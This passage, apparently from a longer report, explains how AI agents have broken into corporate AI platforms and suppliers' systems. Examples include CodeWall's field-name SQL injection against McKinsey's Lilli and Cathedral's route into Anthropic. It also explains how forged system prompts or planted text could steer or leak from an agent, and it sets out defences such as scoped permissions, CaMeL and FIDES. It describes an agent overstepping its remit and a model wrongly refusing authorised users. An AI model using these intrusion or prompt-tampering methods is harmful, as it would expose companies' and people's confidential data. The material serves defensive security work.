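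## AI agents that break into the systems around a corporate agent

Keeping the real limit from the purchasing agent protects that number only against attackers who have to go through that agent. The finance department still has it in a spreadsheet, and a database stores the board agent's past conversations about it. An attacker who can read that database doesn't have to mislead any model, so resistance to prompt injection doesn't stop the attack.

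The board agent is surrounded by ordinary software. The finance director types a question into a web page, which passes it to the server that runs the harness and saves the conversation. A flaw in the page, the server or the systems behind them can expose the same secrets as a successful injection. Finding such flaws used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI agents can now do much of the work.

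### CodeWall's test of Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey launched an internal AI platform called Lilli in 2023. Employees use it to ask questions, analyse documents and search the firm's past research, and enter more than 500,000 prompts a month. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the security startup CodeWall describes how an autonomous agent it had built attacked Lilli in February 2026. The agent had no password and no inside knowledge, and nobody guided it during the attack.

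CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that an AI model had suggested McKinsey as the target when he asked it for well-known organisations with public rules for reporting security flaws.

The agent first found the documentation for Lilli's endpoints, the web addresses where other programs send requests to the platform. McKinsey had left this documentation open to the public. It described more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login.

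One of the 22 wrote users' searches to the database. A program sends a search as a field name and a value, such as the field name "query" and the value "solvent prices". Lilli's software handled the values safely with parameterised queries, the standard protection against SQL injection, but it copied the field names directly into the database command. Programmers normally choose field names themselves, which may be why nobody protected these. An outsider who wrote their own request could put anything in the field name, including part of a database command.

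The agent found that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent. It changed its request fifteen times, using each error to learn more about the command's structure, until the database returned live data. Within two hours of starting, according to CodeWall, it could read and change everything in the production database that McKinsey's staff were using, and the model usage cost $20.

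Price said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used scanner for website flaws, which found nothing. Scanners mostly try known attacks in the usual places, and a field name is an unusual place for an SQL injection.

### What the agent could reach

CodeWall lists the following material, some of which the agent found outside the main database.

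| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million |
| Passages of documents prepared for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| File records | 728,000 |
| AI assistants that staff had set up | 384,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Configurations with system prompts and model settings | 95 |

The chat messages are probably the most revealing item. There were about 800 for every account, all in plain text, and CodeWall says staff used Lilli to discuss strategy, client work, finances and acquisitions. An AI platform keeps a single record of a consultant's half-formed thoughts about a deal, which used to be scattered across emails, notebooks and conversations. At Tarnbrook, the finance director's questions to the board agent might reveal the acquisition even if the deal files were secure.

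The retrieval index also holds a second copy of each document's text, stored as passages. Restrictions on who can open the original do not protect this copy unless someone builds them into the index as well.

The agent also combined the SQL injection with a flaw in which a server checks that a record exists but not whether the requester is allowed to see it. This let the agent read individual employees' search histories. A rival could learn a good deal from these searches, even without the results.

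It is less clear how much of the files' contents the agent could read. The 728,000 records included 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets. CodeWall calls the file names themselves sensitive and mentions direct download addresses, but it doesn't say that its agent opened any files. File names alone can be damaging. If Tarnbrook had a spreadsheet named after its competitor with the word "valuation" at the end, someone could learn about the acquisition without opening it.

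### Changing what the agent tells its users

The same database contained the system prompts that determined how Lilli answered questions, which sources it cited and what it refused to do. CodeWall argues that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts with a single request, without changing Lilli's code, because the flaw allowed writing as well as reading.

Rewriting a system prompt gives an attacker far more control than planting text in an email. The email affects the agent only when a search retrieves it, and the model may recognise it as hostile. The system prompt goes into every conversation with every user, and developers train models to give it priority. The model that best resists instructions from strangers may also follow a forged system prompt most faithfully.

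Suppose the board agent values Tarnbrook's competitor with a simple formula:

value = yearly profit ÷ discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly return that Tarnbrook requires on its money. If the competitor earns $6 million a year and the rate is 10%, the competitor is worth $60 million. A rival bidder who could edit the system prompt might add a line telling the agent to use 12% in every valuation. The competitor would then seem to be worth $50 million, and Tarnbrook might drop out of the bidding $10 million too early. A system that monitors outgoing data would not detect the change, because no data would have left the company.

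The directors might not notice either, because 12% is a defensible rate. The finance director might notice if the company had always used 10%. This kind of attack therefore works best on assumptions that people rarely check, and a company that relies on its agent for such details is more vulnerable to it.

CodeWall suggests that an attacker could also steal data by changing the prompts to make the model include confidential facts in its answers, which consultants might then copy into documents for clients. Other changes could remove the model's safety rules or tell it to obey instructions it finds in documents, which would make ordinary prompt injection much easier. Even an attacker who could only read the prompts could use them to help build the kind of imitation on which an attacking AI can rehearse.

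Whether a modified prompt leaves a trace in the logs depends on the company, though CodeWall says it leaves none. Databases can record every change, and a company can compare its stored prompts with an approved copy, but CodeWall is probably right that few do so. Its agent didn't alter any prompts, so the test showed that an attacker could have changed them but not how long McKinsey's staff would have taken to notice bad advice.

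### What McKinsey says

McKinsey confirmed the flaw and told The Stack that it had fixed the problem within hours of learning about it. The company investigated with the help of an outside forensics firm and found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

This is compatible with most of CodeWall's account. McKinsey's statement is about what someone did read, while CodeWall describes what its agent could have read and says the agent looked at only as much as it needed to confirm each flaw. Even if CodeWall took almost nothing, a thief could have taken everything in the first list.

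The two accounts are harder to reconcile on how bad the exposure was. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and was looking for customers when it published its results, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, while McKinsey needs its clients to trust it with their secrets. The "no evidence" statement also depends on how complete the investigators' logs were, and the flaw may have been open for more than two years. The statement covers only client data, not McKinsey's own research, its employees' search histories or the system prompts.

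*Incident 1412* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, gives both accounts but cites only CodeWall's post, so CodeWall is the only source for the exact figures. Price says that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, which makes them somewhat more credible, but it did not necessarily confirm them.

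It is also questionable whether CodeWall had permission to run the test. Price told The Stack that he considered following McKinsey's published disclosure policy to be explicit authorisation. CodeWall didn't arrange the test with McKinsey beforehand, and when it reported the flaw, it asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

McKinsey could repair Lilli because the firm had built it. In October 2026, the startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems through software made by other companies.

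Four former staff members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral earlier in the year. Cathedral presented its work as part of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report security flaws under set rules. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through the kind of software that almost every company buys for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has named the suppliers or the flaws.

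Cathedral's account comes from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed. According to the draft, the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat service. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's advanced models.

In *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Yildirim (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had gained access to a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. This access included business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model) or users' conversations with Claude.

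Anthropic also disputes the 12 hours. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cybersecurity lead, Logan Graham, wrote that the attack had taken "several days". Both figures may be correct. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so Cathedral may have started counting when its agents turned to the suppliers' products. If Anthropic's account is right, the case is fairly good evidence that careful security works against AI attackers, and also evidence that they will look for another way in.

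An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported the intrusion, and that the company "shut off their access the same day". Tangermann (2026) adds in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

That is a better result than McKinsey's, where an intruder could apparently have stayed unnoticed. But "some" implies that Anthropic missed the rest until Cathedral told it. The same day may also be too late if the intruder has already copied a salary list or a meeting transcript.

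The two companies also disagree about the rules. Graham called Cathedral's approach "unusual and out of scope" because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research. A company can invite outsiders to attack its own systems, but it can't easily authorize them to attack its suppliers' systems. Criminals can attack suppliers without authorization, so a test that stays within the rules may miss the route they would use.

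Chowdhary reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating what the findings meant for national security. An unnamed Trump administration official agreed with Cathedral, telling the Washington Post that Chinese hackers might be able to do the same. Like CodeWall, Cathedral benefits from alarm about such attacks. A week after the story appeared, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, announced that it would work with Cathedral to test its own defences. Wright found that Cathedral's website showed only its name and that its X account had no posts, so outsiders had little from the company itself to check.

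Anthropic can reasonably call the damage limited because its most valuable secrets, the model weights, stayed out of reach. A company like Tarnbrook might not be able to, because its most valuable secrets include merger talks, which people discuss in meetings and on internal chat services. If Tarnbrook records its board meetings so that an agent can draft the minutes, a flaw in the recording software could expose the discussions without anyone attacking the agent.

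An attacker can also take over an employee's account. Yildirim mentions an "ethical hack" of OpenAI in which software flaws exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Whoever controls the finance director's account at Tarnbrook can read earlier conversations with the board agent and ask it for the maximum bid.

### Attacks outside authorised tests

CodeWall and Cathedral wanted publicity and reported what they found. There is less evidence about attackers who want to stay hidden. Chowdhary recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. More recently, a Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used agents running on DeepSeek and Claude Code against more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100 business sites in several weeks. Yildirim, citing Reuters, says nobody knows how much data the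 hacker stole, if any.

*First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, September 2026) described a breach that the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) was investigating. An AI agent had allegedly logged in to a system, discovered a vulnerability and gained access to personal data. "First" here means the first reported to the agency, and earlier breaches of this kind may have gone unreported or unrecognised. Reporting a breach also doesn't mean that the agency has confirmed it. The agency received more than 2,700 breach notifications in 2025, and its newsletter, *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (AEPD, 2026), explains that a notification doesn't necessarily lead to formal proceedings.

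A month later, CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, warned that AI agents had accessed confidential corporate data. *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CERT-In also said automation speeds up the exploitation of security weaknesses. The warning deserves some weight because national response teams hear about incidents that companies keep quiet. But it is advice to companies, and is weaker evidence than an investigation of a particular breach would be.

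Tangermann notes that in 2026, models being tested at several AI laboratories also entered real companies' systems. These cases are strong evidence that current models can break into a real company, though they show little about how often criminals use such agents.

### Old flaws and cheaper attacks

Most of the flaws are familiar. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11, told The Stack that the Lilli case "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". McKinsey could have required a login at every endpoint and accepted only field names from a fixed list, and neither measure involves AI. Sophos, a security company, similarly wrote that nothing in Anthropic's testing incidents "changes the defensive playbook". It still recommends exposing fewer systems to the internet, controlling logins strictly and limiting what an intruder can reach, because a machine can use a stolen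 password as well as a person can.

Rai saw something new in the 95 system prompts that an attacker could have changed. Companies have some experience of checking whether an intruder has falsified records in an ordinary database, but few have any experience of checking whether someone has changed how their software reasons.

The attackers' speed is also new. CodeWall's agent found the flaw on Saturday, 28 February 2026. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on Sunday, and McKinsey replied and closed the open endpoints on Monday. That was quick by the usual standards, but the break-in took only two hours, so a thief would have had the whole weekend to steal data. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) predicts that more capable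 models will enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale" and also strengthen defences.

Lower cost may matter even more for a company of Tarnbrook's size. An attack is worth making if

chance of success × value of the stolen data > cost of the attack

The hacker who targeted 1,200 websites broke into about 8% of them. If an attacker has an 8% chance of success and hiring a skilled person for one attempt costs $20,000 (an invented figure), the attempt is profitable only if the data is worth more than $250,000. At the $20 that CodeWall spent on Lilli, the threshold falls to $250. The $20 leaves out the cost of building the agent, and many targets would take longer, but even at a hundred times that price the threshold would be only $25,000. Many companies have stayed safe partly because nobody thought them worth a skilled attacker's time, and they can no longer rely on that.

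Because each attempt takes little effort, an attacker can also be thorough. A person with time to examine ten of Lilli's 200 endpoints, chosen at random, would have had about a 5% chance of including the one with the SQL injection vulnerability. People rarely have the persistence to examine all 200, but an agent can do so, return to the odd error message that a tired tester would ignore, and start again whenever the company changes its software.

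Defenders can use the same methods. Tarnbrook could run a similar agent against its own systems every week, with the advantage of seeing the source code, and fix flaws before anyone else finds them. In October 2026, researchers used an OpenAI model to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to Wright. Attackers could have found the same flaws. Organisations around the world then took their sites offline while they installed the fix.

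Tarnbrook can't repair its suppliers' software, though. If its human resources system, meeting recorder and sales database come from three companies, it depends on all three to find and fix the flaws in their products. Until they do, it can only limit what an intruder gains by breaking into each product, mainly by giving the product credentials with as little access as possible.

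## Access control for agents

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can expose when someone misleads it. This depends largely on whose credential the agent uses.

### Whose account the agent uses

The quickest way to give an agent access is through a shared service account, which several programs use to log in to the same systems. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a company that gives a purchasing assistant an existing shared account to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices, placed orders without competitive bidding and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent did this without being attacked, but an attacker could have misled it into doing the same. Because other programs use the account too, the company may not be able to tell from the logs which one acted, and it can't close the account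 without stopping them all.

An agent can instead use the access of the person it works for. When Tarnbrook's finance director logs in, the director's agent receives a token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of permission. An intern's agent can then open only the intern's files, but the finance director's agent can open the acquisition file even while working on a travel budget. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, that people commonly give their own logins to agents. This makes it hard to tell later whether the person or the agent did something.

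The agent can also have its own account. Tarnbrook can then keep the coating recipe out of its reach, log its actions separately and close the account in an emergency. But many people use the same agent, so its account needs access to the forecasts for the finance director and the contracts for the lawyers. It ends up with more access than most of the people who can ask the agent questions.

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions, and tying them to the identity of the user or system that operates it. A file store can then check both identities and refuse access to a file unless both the agent and the user are allowed to open it.

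### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a folder containing billing records. A user who couldn't write there told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

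*Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026), written by three lawyers at the firm Cravath, describes how an AI tool could make the same mistake. In its hypothetical scenario, a company rushes to launch an internal agent, connects it to live databases and rejects proposed limits on the agent's access. A week later, an intern claims to be a board member preparing for the next meeting and asks about strategic priorities, including acquisition targets. The tool replies with discussion points and a list of targets from earlier board minutes.

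The tool had permission to read the minutes, although the intern did not, and it could not verify the intern's claim from the text alone. The company could easily have checked the claim, because employees normally have to log in before using an internal tool. If the login system passes the verified identity directly to the search software, nothing the intern types can change which files the search covers.

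Norris and colleagues advise companies to give each person the same access to data through an AI tool as that person already has without it. They apply this to training as well as retrieval. A model trained on board minutes may repeat them to anyone who uses it, and removing them from the model afterwards is difficult. Retrieval is safer for secret documents because software can check permissions on every request.

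### Why the check has to come before retrieval

Tarnbrook could let the agent load the minutes for every user and instruct the model to discuss them only with directors. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this idea in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. In 500 scenarios, they gave a model a secret and a password and told it to reveal the secret only to users who supplied the password.

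The strongest models, GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, withheld the secret every time users without the password simply asked for it. But GPT-4o also withheld it from about 17% of users who had the correct password. When Sam and colleagues put the unauthorised requests into a standard jailbreak template, o3 still protected the secret and password every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in only 40% of cases and the small open-weight model Qwen-3 14B in 15%. These models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may do better, but the task was also far easier than judging who may see which parts of a set of board minutes.

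A second model could enforce access rules. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system in which a language model checks both requests and answers against employees' roles. The system was correct 85% of the time on synthetic data, an accuracy its developers consider too low for real use. An ordinary permission check compares an identity with a list, so it can be wrong only if the list or the software is wrong.

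A model can also leak a secret that it never states. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number and then gave them ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight refused to reveal the number when asked directly, but a program trained on each model's outputs could often work out short numbers from its answers to the unrelated requests. Two of the eight models largely resisted. The danger is limited because the attacker needs to train the program on the same model and know how many digits the number has. But a rival could probably guess the number of digits in Tarnbrook's maximum bid. More capable models also tended to leak more, so waiting for a better model may not help.

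### Permission-aware retrieval

The safer design keeps forbidden passages out of the context window altogether. For a question from Tarnbrook's intern, it would work as follows:

1. The intern logs in, and the login system passes the intern's verified identity to the retrieval software.
2. The model writes a search query. The software attaches the identities of the intern and the agent itself, so the model can't change them.
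3. The software looks up which documents both the intern and the agent may open.
4. It searches only the passages from those documents and ranks them by relevance.
5. It checks the permissions of the best passages again at the source, in case they have changed since it built the index.
6. It puts the remaining passages into the context window and logs its decisions.

*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI in companies, would also check the purpose of a request and whether a permission has expired. It recommends logging the query, the identity, the version of each document and the reason for allowing or refusing access. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) supports the second check in step 5, arguing that verifying the user once before the search is no longer enough.

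*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways for software to carry out step 4. The software can attach permission labels to every passage, or it can keep a separate index for each group of readers. A separate index would suit the acquisition papers, because a wrong label on one passage couldn't bring it into an ordinary employee's search. For the rest of Tarnbrook's files, labels would be more practical than hundreds of overlapping indexes.

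Some systems rank all the passages first and then remove those the user isn't allowed to read. This keeps the restricted text from the model, but if an intern asks about a competitor and the ten best matches all come from a restricted acquisition file, the intern gets an empty result. That can hint that the company has restricted files about the competitor.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, reports a test in which moving the permission check into the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, which is weak evidence on its own. The stronger reason to check permissions in the database is that it applies the same rule however anyone words the question.

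The rule still depends on accurate permissions, which can go wrong in several ways, such as being out of date. Suppose the index copies permissions from the file store every midnight, and an employee leaves the acquisition team at nine in the morning. Without the second check in step 5, that employee could search the acquisition papers for another 15 hours.

Permissions can also be too broad in the source system. Someone may have opened a folder to the whole company for one meeting and forgotten to restrict it again. Few employees would find the folder by browsing, but an agent searches by meaning and can find its files in seconds. The permission check then works as designed and lets the agent return them. Tarnbrook therefore has to look for sensitive files with wide access before it connects the agent.

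Copies can lose the restrictions of the original. If the board agent summarises the acquisition file and saves the summary in a folder open to 300 managers, all 300 can read it. The same can happen when software copies text into a search index or an agent's memory. A cautious rule is to let people read a summary only if they may read everything that went into it:

readers of the summary = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2 ∩ …

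The symbol ∩ means "those who are in both". If 40 people may read the cash forecast, 12 may read the acquisition file and 9 are on both lists, only those 9 may read a summary of both. This rule will sometimes keep people from reading a harmless summary, so someone needs the authority to release it.

The survey found no safe way to make up for missing or wrong labels. Some defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels. Filters that identify confidential material from the wording of a question caught only 74% of it when users left out the project's name. Employees at Tarnbrook might have good reasons to avoid naming the acquisition, so such a filter could miss confidential material about it.

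Even perfect labels don't protect a secret that can be pieced together from several fragments, because an employee may have permission to read every fragment.

### Permissions for one task

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions prevents the intern's trick, but an agent working for the finance director can still open nearly everything. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its current task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that an attacker who misleads an agent with an injected instruction can use any access the agent has beyond what its task requires. Agents also often choose a tool with wide permissions when a more limited one would do.

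*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the rule at several levels. A company can limit which tools an agent sees, whether the agent may use a tool at a given step, and which file or recipient it may name. The company can also limit how much of a document a tool returns and what access the agent passes on to a helper. Permission to "use email" might therefore become permission to send one message to the lawyers handling a merger.

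Companies can also limit how long an agent's access lasts. If the board agent needs the acquisition file for two hours a week, a permanent credential leaves the file open for all 168 hours, while one that expires after each task cuts that time by about 99%. This mainly helps against someone who steals the credential. It helps less against malicious text planted in a document, because the agent reads that text while its credential is still valid. NIST notes that companies often leave long-lived keys unprotected in settings files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. It recommends short-lived tokens that work only for a particular system, and mentions a standard that makes a stolen token useless without a second, secret key.

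Read and write permissions should be separate. An agent that analyses test results needs to read them, but without write permission it can't falsify them.

When an agent passes work to another agent, the permissions should only get narrower. If the second agent in the ServiceNow attack had received only the permissions needed to categorise one ticket, it couldn't have opened the restricted one. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, still in development, that would carry such limits along a chain of agents.

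### One request by the board agent

At 10:00 on a Tuesday, the finance director asks the board agent for the cash-flow paper for the June meeting. An authorisation server, which is a program that issues tokens, works out the grant:

grant = what the director may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the task needs

Tarnbrook has a template for cash-flow papers that lists what the task needs. The server selects it from the director's request before the agent reads anything written by an outsider. The agent receives a token with these permissions:

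| System | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| Finance folder | Read three forecast spreadsheets | Open other files or change a figure |
| Contracts folder | Read the loan contract | Open other contracts |
| Company secretary's mailbox | Read messages from the bank's verified address since 1 May | Read other messages or send email |
| June board folder | Create and save one draft | Open, change or delete other papers |
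| Acquisition file, web and research agent | Nothing | Use them at all |

The grant ends when the agent saves the finished draft or at 11:00, whichever comes first. At 10:15, the board agent asks a helper agent to check the arithmetic. The helper gets a token that lets it read one spreadsheet until 10:25. The helper can't request the loan contract, and its token can't outlast the board agent's. At 10:40, the board agent saves the draft and the server cancels the original token.

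Suppose an attacker has taken over the bank's mailbox and put hidden instructions in its letter, telling the agent to find the maximum bid. The agent may follow them, but the file store denies access to the acquisition file because this token doesn't cover it. The finance director could open that file, and so could the board agent when working on an acquisition paper.

The template may also leave out something the agent needs. If the loan contract refers to an amendment in a separate file, the agent has to ask the director for access. When such requests are frequent, people start approving them without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. The Frontier Model Forum treats granting and cancelling permissions for each task as an unsolved problem, partly because much of an agent's usefulness comes from recurring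 work that nobody wants to approve every day.

### How much task-scoped permissions reduce exposure

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measures the effect of limiting an agent's permissions to those its task needs, using a fictional company with six departments. The data set contains 600 tasks, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict these permissions from the task descriptions, then tested it on the other 100.

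The exposure score is the sum of the weights of an agent's permissions, where each permission is weighted 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions has a score of 31. The table shows how much of that score each method removed, and how many tasks lost a permission they needed.

| Method | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Limits by department | 27.9% | 2% |
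| Predicted needs of the task | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task removed about three times as much exposure as limiting them by department, but nearly a quarter of the tasks would have failed or needed someone to grant more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without enough access, and no version met that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, making the same prediction, left only 11% without enough access but gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need.

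The 84.4% is the reduction in exposure compared with an agent that has every permission, which a careful company wouldn't deploy. Predicting which permissions a task needs also removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under department limits. The study didn't attack any agents, so it doesn't show whether fewer attacks would succeed, and its score counts a wrongly removed permission as an improvement.

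An attacker who can influence the task description can corrupt the prediction and make the model grant too much access. Noyan added fixed rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web. The rules made no difference while the prediction worked. Without the prediction, they reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Many of these tasks needed only one action from a forbidden pair, and Noyan suggests blocking the second action only when an agent tries to use both.

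The permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining excess risk. It covered both harmless and secret tables, so no prediction could separate them. Tarnbrook would have the same problem with a permission to "read the finance folder" if the folder held both travel budgets and acquisition forecasts. Moving the forecasts to a separate folder might help more than using a better model. Templates like the one for cash-flow papers also remove the need for prediction in routine work, but someone has to write and maintain them.

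### Official work on agent identity

Official guidance on access control for agents is still at an early stage. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on how agents prove their identity.

Earlier that month, another part of NIST had asked for comments on a possible project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), includes questions about how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent should act on someone's behalf. Another question, on the problem of combined fragments, is how to decide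 whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources.

Booth and colleagues plan a practical guide with examples built from commercial products. The first phase would cover agents inside a company but not untrusted agents from elsewhere, so it wouldn't help Tarnbrook with a supplier's agent. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing still described the project as planned. NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) two weeks before the talk.

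In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They advise US government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. But PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) quotes the intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across agencies.

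Experts differ on how well existing standards fit agents. NIST argues that they already provide the essentials, including short-lived and narrowly limited tokens. The Frontier Model Forum objects that the standards' designers assumed predictable software and a single user or machine behind each request. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that agents need detailed permission checks that many companies' systems don't yet provide. These views are compatible because a token can already limit an agent to reading three spreadsheets until 11:00, but no standard can determine which spreadsheets the agent needs.

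### When the agent needs the secret

The cash-flow paper was an easy case because the agent didn't need the acquisition file. When the finance director asks for a paper on the acquisition itself, the agent needs access to the maximum bid. It may also need documents from the competitor's lawyers, and text planted in one of those documents could lead the agent to include the bid in a message to the lawyers or in a link in the draft.

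The permission checks would allow the agent to read the bid, because the director and the agent are both authorized to read it and the task requires it. No agent exceeded its permissions in OMNI-LEAK either. Preventing such a leak requires controlling where the data can go after the agent reads it.

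## Isolating secret data from untrusted text and outside channels

A valid credential lets an agent into a system, but OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle which actions the agent may take there. Isolation limits those actions. It follows David C's advice to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and uses conventional software to keep secrets such as the maximum bid from leaking when that happens.

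### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest design rule of this kind. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change systems or communicate externally.

A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta drew on Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C is broader than his third capability because it includes changing systems as well as sending data out.

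Tarnbrook could comply by removing any one property from the board agent.

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the deal files and email the directors | Outsiders' emails, the competitor's documents and the web |
| B | Search the web and answer routine email | Forecasts, contracts and deal files |
| C | Read the deal files and the competitor's documents, and show the finance director a draft | Sending email, changing records, and loading links or images |

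Removing property C suits the acquisition paper best. The finance director should see the draft as plain text, because the EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in an answer.

An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the open web without access to secrets, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in the context window, but the agent can no longer send anything to the attacker.

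Meta cautions that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that a supervisor may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule is also coarse, because a single outside email in the context window counts as untrusted input for the whole session, even if it is unrelated to the message the agent is about to send.

### A planner and a reader

Willison proposed a finer separation in 2023, using two models. The planner receives only trusted requests and chooses which tools to use. The reader handles untrusted text but has no tools.

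Suppose the finance director asks for a summary of the latest letter from the competitor's lawyers and wants it sent to Tarnbrook's merger team. The planner produces three steps: fetch the letter, have the reader summarise it, and email the summary to the team. The planner refers to the letter and the summary by name, as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell, and never receives their contents. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the maximum bid to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but the reader can't send email or open the deal files, so the worst it can do is write a false summary.

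Separating the planner from the reader protects the choice of actions better than the data those actions use. If the finance director asks the agent to send a document to the address given in a letter, the planner correctly chooses the email tool, but text planted in the letter can still make the reader return the wrong address.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, tries to close this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it combines the planner and reader with tags that record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. If the finance director asks the board agent to send the draft paper to the address in the merger lawyer's latest email, CaMeL would work as follows:

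1. The planner sees the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has the reader extract an address, opens the draft and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is a conventional program, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and stores it with tags for its source and its permitted readers.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the reader and accepts only an email address in return. The address inherits the email's tags.
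4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason.
5. The policy for sending email finds that the address came from the body of an email and that its owner isn't a permitted reader of the draft. It denies the call.

Planted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it can't add a new step. In this example, the policy would also block a genuine new address from the lawyer, so the finance director would have to supply it directly.

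### FIDES and information-flow labels

Information-flow control labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and checks the labels before any action that could release the data. CaMeL's tags are one form of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes another, Microsoft's FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance.

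Every item in FIDES has a set of permitted readers and a trust label. When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, the software works out the label of the result:

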